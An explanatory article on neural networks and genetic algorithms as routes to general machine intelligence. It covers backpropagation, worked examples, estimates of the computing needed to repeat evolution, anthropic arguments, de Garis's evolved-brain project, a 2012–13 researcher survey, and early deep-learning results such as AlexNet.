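# Massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms as routes to general machine intelligence: the evidence by the late 2010s

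## What are neural networks and genetic algorithms, and why run them in parallel?

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units with adjustable connections between them, loosely modelled on the nerve cells of a brain. A genetic algorithm is a search procedure modelled on evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds new candidates from the better ones. Researchers have long proposed both as routes to general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform most of the mental tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones. Both ideas date from the early decades of the electronic computer, but in the 2010s researchers could run them with far more computing power than before.

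Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, treated neural networks and genetic algorithms as examples of one philosophy. Early AI researchers had expected to write out the rules of intelligence by hand. By the 1990s many of them thought those rules were too complex to write out, and preferred to write very simple rules and let intelligent behaviour emerge from applying them many times at once. In a neural network, the simple rules govern how a unit responds and how its connections change. In a genetic algorithm, they are random variation and selection. Although the two methods learn in very different ways, they can be combined. A genetic algorithm can search for the connection strengths of a neural network, which is known as neuroevolution.

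### From one unit to a network

A unit receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used a function that squeezes any total x into the range between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1, which is a constant it adds to every total. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the total is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 and the output is about 0.73. The weights, including the bias, are also called parameters and determine what the unit computes.

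A network arranges such units in layers. Data enter at the input layer, each layer feeds the next, and the answer appears at the output layer. The layers in between consist of hidden units, so called because the task doesn't specify what they should do. These units are the reason for having a network, and they depend on the nonlinear function. Without it, adding layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

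Rumelhart and colleagues used a small puzzle to show what hidden units add. A network had to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs read the same from both ends. No single input gives any evidence about symmetry, so a network that merely adds up the evidence from each input cannot solve the problem. A network with two hidden units learned a solution that nobody had programmed, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero and left both hidden units off. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensures that no other pattern cancels.

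### Gradient descent and backpropagation

The network found it by gradient descent. First comes a measure of error. For each example, take the difference between the actual output y and the desired output d, and square it; the total error E is half the sum of these squares over all outputs and examples. Then picture E as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every weight. Gradient descent works out how steeply the ground slopes in each direction and moves every weight a little way downhill:

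change in w = −ε × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to the weight w, and ε is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many times.

Slopes are hard to find for weights deep inside the network, and backpropagation finds them with the chain rule of calculus. Suppose the unit from the example above is the output unit, and the right answer was 1. The error changes with the output at the rate y − d, or 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. The output changes with the unit's total at the rate y(1 − y), or about 0.20. The error therefore changes with the total at the product of these rates, about −0.05. The slope for each weight is this product times the input on that weight's connection. The weight of 2 had an input of 1, so its slope is about −0.05, and raising it would reduce the error. The weight of −1 had an input of 0, so its slope is 0 and it doesn't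 change.

To go down a layer, the algorithm multiplies that −0.05 by the weight between a hidden unit and the output unit. If a hidden unit feeds several others, the algorithm adds up what it gets from each. The result plays the same role for the hidden unit that y − d played for the output, and the calculation repeats, layer by layer, back to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore give a slope for every weight, and the backward pass takes only a small multiple of the forward pass's computation, however many weights the network has.

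A procedure that only goes downhill can get stuck in a local minimum, a low point that is not the lowest. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this but found that it rarely caused problems except in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections opened ways around the barriers that trapped the procedure. They also said that their procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. The networks therefore resemble brains in their units and connections, but much less in how their weights are set.

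### Labels, raw text and rewards

What a network can learn depends on where the measure of error comes from. In supervised learning, somebody labels each example input with the right output. Rumelhart and colleagues used this method on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, which they expressed as 104 facts such as who is whose aunt. They trained a network on 100 of the facts, and it got the other four right. Its hidden units had come to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the inputs did not state these explicitly.

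A neural network can learn from raw text without labels by predicting the next word in a passage, because the text itself supplies the answer. *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (Yao, 1999) defined unsupervised learning as learning from correlations in the input data alone, with no information about correct outputs. Predicting text fits that definition in that nobody marks the right answers, but the calculation is the same as in supervised learning, with an error computed at every word. This allows training on much more data, since people have written far more text than anyone could label.

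In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a reward that shows how well it did, but not what it should have done instead. Turing (1950) argued that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. Backpropagation can still help once another procedure has turned the rewards into an error for the network's outputs, but the rewards provide little information to learn from.

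### A genetic algorithm, step by step

A genetic algorithm needs a way to write down candidate solutions, often as strings of ones and zeros, and a fitness function that scores each candidate. Mitchell's simple version starts with a random population and scores every member. It then picks pairs of parents at random, with fitter members more likely to be chosen. With some probability (0.7 in her example), it crosses the two over by cutting both strings at the same random point and swapping the pieces. For example, 10000100 and 11111111, cut after the third digit, produce 10011111 and 11100100. The algorithm then mutates the offspring, flipping each digit with a small probability, such as one in a thousand. When there are enough offspring, they replace the old population and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is called a generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations, sometimes more.

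Chance matters throughout a genetic algorithm's run. Mitchell works through one generation of four strings of eight digits, where fitness is the number of ones. The scores start at 2, 6, 1 and 3. After selection, one crossover and two mutations, they are 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the best string has been lost. Many versions guard against this by copying the best candidates unchanged into the next generation.

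### One step of each, by hand

One problem small enough to do on paper is finding the x that makes F(x) = −(x − 3)² as large as possible. The search starts with four candidates and has to find the maximum, which is at x = 3, where F is 0.

| Candidate x | Fitness F(x) | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | dropped |
| 1 | −4 | kept |
| 4 | −1 | kept |
| 6 | −9 | dropped |

The algorithm keeps the best two candidates, 1 and 4, and gives each a mutated child by adding a random number. If that number is −0.5 both times, the children are 0.5, which scores −6.25, and 3.5, which scores −0.25. The new population is 1, 4, 0.5 and 3.5. One mutation lowered fitness and the other raised it, but the population's average fitness rose from −5.75 to −2.875, and the next round of selection will keep 3.5 and 4. Crossover has little to combine when each candidate is a single number, though some versions average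 the parents, which here would give 2.5.

Gradient descent needs only one candidate. The error to reduce is (x − 3)², the negative of F, and its slope is 2(x − 3). At x = 0 the slope is −6, so the error falls as x rises. With a step size of 0.25, x moves to 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and the error drops from 9 to 2.25. This step used no random numbers and produced no worse children to discard.

The candidates 0 and 6 both have a fitness of −9, so a fitness test cannot distinguish them, although one is too low and the other too high. Their slopes, −6 and +6, show which way to move each candidate to get closer to the answer. This is a small advantage with one weight. With a million weights, one backward pass yields a million slopes, while one fitness test still returns a single number for the whole network. If a mutation changes all the weights at once and the score improves, the score doesn't show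 which changes helped. Finding out by changing one weight at a time would take a million further tests.

Backpropagation needs an error that varies smoothly with the weights, but the fitness measure in an evolutionary algorithm does not have to. Fitness can be the result of a game or the number of connections in the network, and, as Yao pointed out, the same evolutionary program can train many different kinds of network. He also thought evolutionary methods were less likely to get stuck in local minima, which he considered a frequent problem with backpropagation. This seems to conflict with the 1986 report by Rumelhart and colleagues that backpropagation rarely got stuck in poor local minima. The disagreement may partly reflect different networks, since they did find the problem in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

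Crossover is a weak point when the candidates are neural networks, because two networks can do exactly the same thing with their hidden units in a different order. If one has useful units A and B, in that order, and the other has B and A, cutting both in the middle and swapping halves gives one child A twice and the other B twice. Each child has lost half of what its parents could do. Yao called this the permutation problem, and it is one reason researchers who evolve networks have often relied on mutation alone.

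Early speed comparisons between the two methods were inconclusive. In three tests that Yao cites, a genetic algorithm took about 3 hours and 20 minutes, while a gradient method took 23 hours and 40 minutes. Kitano found that a genetic algorithm followed by backpropagation at best matched the faster variants of backpropagation on very small networks, and was far less efficient on larger ones. Yao attributed the conflict at least partly to unequal comparisons, such as testing a fast evolutionary method against a plain version of backpropagation. All of these networks were tiny by later standards, so the results are weak evidence about networks with millions of weights, but Kitano's is the more relevant because it covered networks of different sizes.

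### Where the methods came from

Turing's 1950 paper already contains much of this. He suggested programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Backpropagation would later trace causes of that sort automatically. Muehlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, recounts that an earlier paper by Turing had described machines made of simple neuron-like units with random connections. In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg in Germany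 used evolution strategies, at first with one parent and one mutated child, to improve the shapes of devices such as airfoils. In the same decade John Holland, at the University of Michigan, invented genetic algorithms, and he set out the theory in a 1975 book. He was less interested in solving engineering problems than in a general theory of adaptation. In his theory, crossover assembles good solutions from smaller building blocks that have proved useful. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) report that how well his theory describes real populations remains controversial.

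In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks without trained hidden layers could not compute certain simple functions, and interest in the field fell. Interest returned in 1986 with a paper on backpropagation, variants of which David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found independently, and the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In its opening chapter, "The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing", McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton argued that people are better than computers at seeing and understanding because the brain has a better architecture for weighing many pieces of information at once. For example, a reader can make out a word even when every letter is smudged, because each letter limits what the others could be.

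### Three senses of "massively parallel"

McClelland and colleagues used parallelism to mean many units working at the same time inside one network. They argued for it partly on grounds of speed. A nerve cell takes some milliseconds to respond, so if recognising a word takes half a second, the brain has time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row. That is far too few for a program that does one small thing at a time, so the brain must do a great deal at each step. Artificial networks are parallel in the same way up to a point. Units in the same layer do not depend on one another, so they can be computed at the same time, but each layer has to wait for the one below. An ordinary processor can still compute the units one at a time and get the same answer more slowly.

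Parallelism can also mean handling many examples at once, which graphics processors made cheap. These chips, originally designed for drawing images, apply the same arithmetic to many numbers simultaneously. This suits training because the slope for each weight is a sum over the separate examples. A machine can compute the slopes for thousands of examples at the same time, add them up, and then change the weights. It must still take the steps one after another, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

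In evolutionary search, "parallel" usually means testing many candidates at once on separate machines. No candidate's test depends on another's, so a hundred machines can score a hundred candidates in roughly the time of one, and each machine needs to report only a number. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) also covers looser arrangements, such as "island" models, in which separate populations evolve on their own and occasionally exchange members. Holland's "implicit parallelism" needs no extra machines. It means that when a genetic algorithm tests one candidate, it also samples every trait that candidate carries.

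Running the work in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of arithmetic. Mitchell also pointed out that a search needs a good strategy for choosing what to test next, as well as many processors to do the testing. In gradient descent, extra machines let each step use more examples, which makes its direction more accurate. In a genetic algorithm, they score more candidates, and how much those scores help the search depends heavily on how many weights it has to set.

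## Why might these methods produce general intelligence, and how much computing would that take?

The human brain is a network of slow units working in parallel, and it has general intelligence. Evolution, which works by variation and selection without foresight, produced that brain. Researchers who favoured neural networks or genetic algorithms could therefore argue that something like their method had already worked once. Whether it could work again on a computer depends on how closely the method resembles the original and how much computing the original used.

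### The argument from the brain

*Computing with structured connectionist networks* pointed out that the brain can recognise a word in about a hundred steps, while the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart noted that neurons work in thousandths of a second and computer components in billionths, which makes the components about a million times faster. The brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons, and in some regions a single neuron receives signals from as many as 100,000 others. Rumelhart thought that a machine's architecture determines which procedures run easily on it, so a search for the procedures behind human thought should begin with an architecture like the brain's.

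Brains show that a large enough network of slow, fairly simple units can be intelligent, but not that intelligence requires such a network. The hundred-step limit applies to neurons because they are slow, and a component a million times faster can do the work of many neurons one after another. The argument also leaves out how a network gets the right connections. In Rumelhart's own account, nearly all of a network's knowledge is in its connections, so an untrained network with a brain's architecture would know almost nothing.

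The philosopher David Chalmers avoided this difficulty by proposing to copy the brain's connections. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be a human-level AI. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a simulated brain might behave intelligently and still have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by judging intelligence on behaviour alone. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can simulate. If so, engineers might still build a machine that uses the same processes. Chalmers gave more weight to the possibility that something non-physical influences the brain, although he saw little evidence for it.

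His argument makes a good case that human-level AI is possible, but the route it supports is copying a brain neuron by neuron, which is different from training a network from random weights. Chalmers listed machine learning as a separate route and thought the main obstacle on any route was finding the right algorithms, with hardware a lesser problem.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that the main obstacle was hardware. He reasoned that if evolution had produced intelligence several times, engineers should be able to produce it too. Octopuses and people descend from a common ancestor with only a primitive net of nerves, yet an octopus can work out how to pull the cork from a bowl with a lobster inside. Crows and ravens solve problems with brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec compared the situation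 to flight, which birds, bats and insects had mastered long before people did. He thought AI programs were failing for lack of computing power, as early aircraft had failed for lack of engine power.

To estimate the shortfall, he assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times per second, for a total of 40 trillion binary changes per second. By a similar measure, the PDP-10, a typical computer in the AI laboratories of the day, managed at most about 10 million. He put the gap at a factor of roughly a million, and a separate calculation from human vision gave 1.6 million. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would let a million dollars buy the power of a human brain by about 1986.

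Moravec later raised his estimate and changed the expected date. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the retina's detection of edges and motion would take a billion computer instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000 to get 100 trillion for the whole brain. A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions per second, so the brain was now equivalent to a hundred million PDP-10s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s.

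John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, answered Moravec's original essay within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power. He also rejected the inference from animals to neural networks. He argued that evolution can only reach designs through earlier animals, so engineers may be able to build some good designs that evolution can't reach.

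McCarthy argued that if computers lacked only speed, a slow one should still get the right answer eventually. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so it should have been possible to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision. This objection is strong for programs that people write by hand but weaker for programs that learn, because a machine that takes two days to process one image cannot learn from a million of them.

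### Two arguments from evolution

Chalmers also set out the premises of the evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles. If an unintelligent process could do that, people can probably do it too, and much faster. He acknowledged that the argument could fail if evolution had needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two arguments here that need different evidence. The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution as a sign that intelligence isn't too hard to make, by whatever method. It runs as follows:

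1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, this was not hard for evolution, in the sense that it took no extraordinary luck.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises but is about one method. It adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, in a reasonable time, the amount of selection that produced human intelligence. If so, genetic algorithms could produce human-level intelligence.

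Few scientists would dispute that evolution produced human intelligence, but the claim that engineers can match evolution is more open to dispute. In the talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman noted that people have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all relatively hard for evolution. People can plan and use theory, while evolution mostly tries small random changes to what is already there. In an essay for Edge, Moravec estimated that machines were growing more complex 10 million times as fast as nervous systems had. However, that estimate measures progress in hardware and doesn't show that anyone knows what to run on it. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that confidence in engineers has to rest on evidence other than evolution, and that someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument,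 since such engineers could solve problems that evolution had failed to solve.

### How much computing would it take to repeat evolution?

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computing they would need, which researchers can at least try to estimate. Shulman and Bostrom counted only animals with nervous systems, since engineers who already have electricity and computers don't need to evolve cells. In a genetic algorithm, testing the candidates usually takes more computing than breeding them. Testing an animal's intelligence would mean simulating its brain, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons.

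Insects have most of the world's neurons. There are about 10^19 insects alive, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total would be 10^24. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

The computing needed to simulate one neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations for each simulated second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million. Splitting the neuron into many compartments multiplies that by another 1,000 to 10,000. A model that summarises whole groups of neurons might need only 1 to 10 operations per neuron for each simulated second.

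Finally, the computer has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is:

neurons × FLOPS per neuron × speed-up = 10^25 × FLOPS per neuron × 10^9

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so multiplying the speed by that number gives the total operations for the whole run.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total operations |
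|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons summarised together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one should be 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time, the Japanese K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, a machine of 10^34 FLOPS was about 120 years away, and one of 10^44 nearly 190. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, because even 10^31 FLOPS would have taken a century to reach.

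The totals also far exceed the computation used to train leading AI models in 2026, which was on the order of 10^26 operations or fewer. The lowest total in the table is about 3 × 10^15 times that number.

This comparison doesn't show that Shulman and Bostrom overestimated the computation needed to repeat evolution. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Evolution produced the brains that did the writing, and thousands of years of culture produced the knowledge in it, so a model trained on text gets the results of both without repeating the computation. It also learns by gradient descent, while the estimate is for a genetic algorithm that starts with the simplest nervous systems and has no human examples. The success of language models bears more directly on the argument from problem difficulty, which covers any method or shortcut engineers might use.

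### Savings and missing costs

Engineers could avoid evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal leave more offspring, and a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as those involved in the continuing competition between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that people would see how to improve. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, using gradually harder tests.

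Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would save. As far as anyone knew, they wrote, it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The difference decides the whole question:

- A saving of 5 orders would reduce the required speed to between 10^29 and 10^39 FLOPS, still far beyond any computer.
- A saving of 10 would leave 10^24 to 10^34.
- A saving of 25 would leave 10^9 to 10^19, and an ordinary personal computer can exceed 10^9.

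They doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

Their calculation also left out the computing that might be needed to simulate a world for the simulated animals to live in. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, so important stages might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom thought a simple artificial world would probably do. If the aim is abstract reasoning, problems in mathematics may be a better test than a realistic forest. Their view is plausible but untested, because nobody has shown how simple a world can be and still lead to general intelligence.

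The same disagreement returned after 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six comparisons with biology to estimate the computing required. One of them, the "evolution anchor", adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give her calculation as:

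10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS per animal = 10^41 operations

The figure of 10^4 FLOPS is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because most animals in the past were very small. Cotra treated the result as a soft upper limit, reasoning that human methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast. Her total is close to the lowest one in the table above, and both imply about 10^25 FLOPS across all living animals at any moment, but she assumed a hundred times more animals with much smaller nervous systems. With the simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's method gives a total thousands of times higher than hers.

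Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that this calculation of evolution's computation counts the activity of neurons but leaves out the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collected attempts to correct for that. Simulating the Earth down to its molecules would raise the total to about 10^60 operations. Ege Erdil instead estimated how much computation the energy Earth has received from the Sun could power at the highest efficiency physics allows, and got 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated his calculation and got 6 × 10^40 using the energy efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of a whole human body. The second figure is slightly below Cotra's.

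Some of these numbers are estimates of the computing evolution used, and others are estimates of what a simulation would need, which depends mostly on how much detail its designer includes. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, thought the evolution anchor deserved a weight of only 3% because he considered evolution such an inefficient method.

### Was evolution lucky?

All these estimates assume that evolution needed only one planet to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, a genetic algorithm might have to repeat the Earth's history a million times before it succeeded. Erdil thought that luck of this kind might raise Cotra's figure by up to six orders of magnitude. It would also weaken the argument from problem difficulty, because a process that needed extraordinary luck is poor evidence that a problem is easy.

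Intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth, because everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Shulman's slides explain it by contrasting intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins evolved. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't.

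How much it weakens the evidence depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main answers with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created, in rooms 1 to 10; if it lands tails, a thousand are created, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers of your kind who actually exist. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone would be in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% would be. Your room number therefore makes heads a hundred times more likely than tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Tails produces a hundred times more people, so it starts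 out a hundred times more likely than heads. Learning your room number then cancels that advantage, leaving even odds.

The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose that intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that it evolved here doesn't favour either case, because in both cases all evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Under the self-indication assumption, the first case is favoured by a factor of about 10^1000, because it contains that many more observers like us. The evolutionary argument would then hold almost regardless of the biological evidence. But under the same assumption, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must be certain that they live in one. Many people will see that as a reason to reject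 the assumption, and they then have to rely on the biological evidence.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is one kind of evidence that survives the selection effect. Observers must find that intelligence evolved once, but they need not find that octopuses are clever too. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and both lineages later developed memory and tool use. This is evidence that getting from the first simple brains to animals as clever as a crow did not require great luck. Luck may still have played a part earlier, since nervous systems evolved only once, or later, since only one lineage reached human intelligence.

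The timing of evolution also gives some evidence. If intelligence requires n "hard steps" in a fixed order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. The Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so people appeared about 80% of the way through. Among planets where intelligence appears at all, the share where it appears that early is 0.8^n. For seven steps that is 21%, the figure Robin Hanson calculated. For twenty it is about 1%, and for a hundred about two in ten billion.

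Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom think at most one occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. However, the model doesn't limit how hard each step was, and a few extremely improbable steps would be enough to make intelligence rare. The late arrival of humans is also evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve.

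Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the self-sampling assumption leaves the evolutionary argument with perhaps moderate support. The position may be a little better for AI, because engineers don't have to evolve life or complex cells and can ignore any luck those steps required. A more troubling possibility is that the earliest nervous systems had some rare property that allowed them to evolve into intelligent brains, and that artificial networks lack it.

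### De Garis's artificial brain

Hugo de Garis tried to evolve an artificial brain without repeating the history of biological evolution. In the early 1990s he evolved small neural networks that made a pair of simulated legs walk, and then others that made a simulated four-legged animal turn or peck at food. He concluded that thousands of such networks, each with its own job, might together make a brain. His computer slowed down with every network he added, so he decided to run the evolution directly on reprogrammable chips.

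de Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, describe the result, the CAM-Brain Machine. It had 72 chips and evolved one network, or module, at a time. A string of about 100,000 bits controlled how the module's neurons grew connections inside a cube of about 14,000 cells. The machine compared the module's output with a target signal, scored it, and bred from the best in a population of about a hundred. After several hundred generations, which took about a second, it stored the winner in memory. The plan was to evolve 64,000 modules with 75 million neurons in total and use them to control a robot kitten with hundreds of behaviours.

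Genobyte finished building the machine in 1999, and experiments began that December. By February 2001 the brain had not been built, and the kitten was still a design, which de Garis and Korkin expected to have running in about two years. The evolved modules they showed came from software simulations. One that had to follow a random curve did so fairly well, but only for a limited time. The manufacturer had also stopped making the chip the machine depended on.

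Judging by de Garis and Korkin's own figures, design work seems to have been a greater difficulty than computing. Evolving 64,000 modules at one second each would take the machine less than 18 hours. But people had to decide what each module should do, how to score it and how to connect it to the others. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour per module for inventing its function and fitness measure, or 32,000 hours in total, and planned on a team of 16 for two years. Dividing the brain into small pieces reduced the computing needed for evolution because it left most of the design to people. Natural selection produced the arrangement of the whole brain, as well as its parts, without designers.

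### What researchers expected in 2012 and 2013

Few AI researchers at the time regarded either method as the obvious route. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) asked 549 people which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 who responded could choose as many approaches as they liked.

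| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science, the study of how people think | 47.9% |
| Designs that join many mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
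| Simulating a whole brain | 29.0% |

The respondents were not a representative sample of the field. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks gave 72 of the responses, while only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. About 250 people belonged to the Greek association for AI, and 26 of them replied. Because people could choose several approaches, those who chose neural networks may also have thought that they would need help from cognitive science, faster hardware or more data. Fewer respondents chose evolutionary algorithms than chose methods not yet discovered.

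## What had large neural networks achieved in vision and language by 2019?

In 2012, a neural network won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin. By 2019, networks trained by gradient descent had become the leading method for recognising images and for many language tasks. Most could do only the task they were trained for, though GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was a partial exception.

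### From handwritten digits to photographs

Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988, where backpropagation allowed him to train networks deep enough to read handwriting, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. His 1989 convolutional network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights, and it learned from 7,291 small greyscale images of digits. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights. Weights that detect a vertical stroke in one corner therefore detect it everywhere, and the network has far fewer weights to learn.

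Training took three days on a workstation. newsmode's *Deep Neural Nets* summarises an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the network 33 years later and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. Adding newer training techniques cut test errors from about 80 to about 30, and more training images reduced them further. Better techniques would therefore have helped even the small networks of that period, though reading digits is much easier than recognising objects in photographs.

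Photographs of the same kind of object vary widely, so a network needs many examples of each kind. Until shortly before 2012, most labelled collections held only tens of thousands of images. ImageNet then provided more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories, labelled by people hired online.

### Sixteen thousand processor cores

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels. The Google experiment, presented at a conference in 2012, used 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The network had nine layers and a billion weights, and was trained to encode each image so that it could reconstruct the original. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Each copy of the network was too big for one machine, so the researchers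 split it across 169 machines and trained five copies on different parts of the data.

The researchers then tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 images. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple image filters scored 74%. When the researchers removed the frames with detectable faces and trained the network again, the best unit scored only 72.5%, which is good evidence that the original unit had learned from faces. Other units responded to cat faces and human bodies. However, the researchers needed labels to find these units, and they chose the best unit and its threshold on the same images they used to score it, so the 81.7% figure somewhat overstates its accuracy.

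Le and colleagues also trained the network further on labelled images from ImageNet. The network then named the right category out of 22,000 for 15.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. Without the pretraining on unlabelled images, the same network scored 13.6%, so pretraining accounted for about a third of the improvement. The rest came from the network and its training on labels.

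### AlexNet

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their network on labelled images from the start. The network, which became known as AlexNet, had 650,000 units and 60 million weights in eight layers. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories by going through 1.2 million examples about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

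The usual score in the ImageNet contest was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the system's five best guesses. In 2012 the winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. The winner averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on ImageNet's full set of 15 million images. One network alone had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won.

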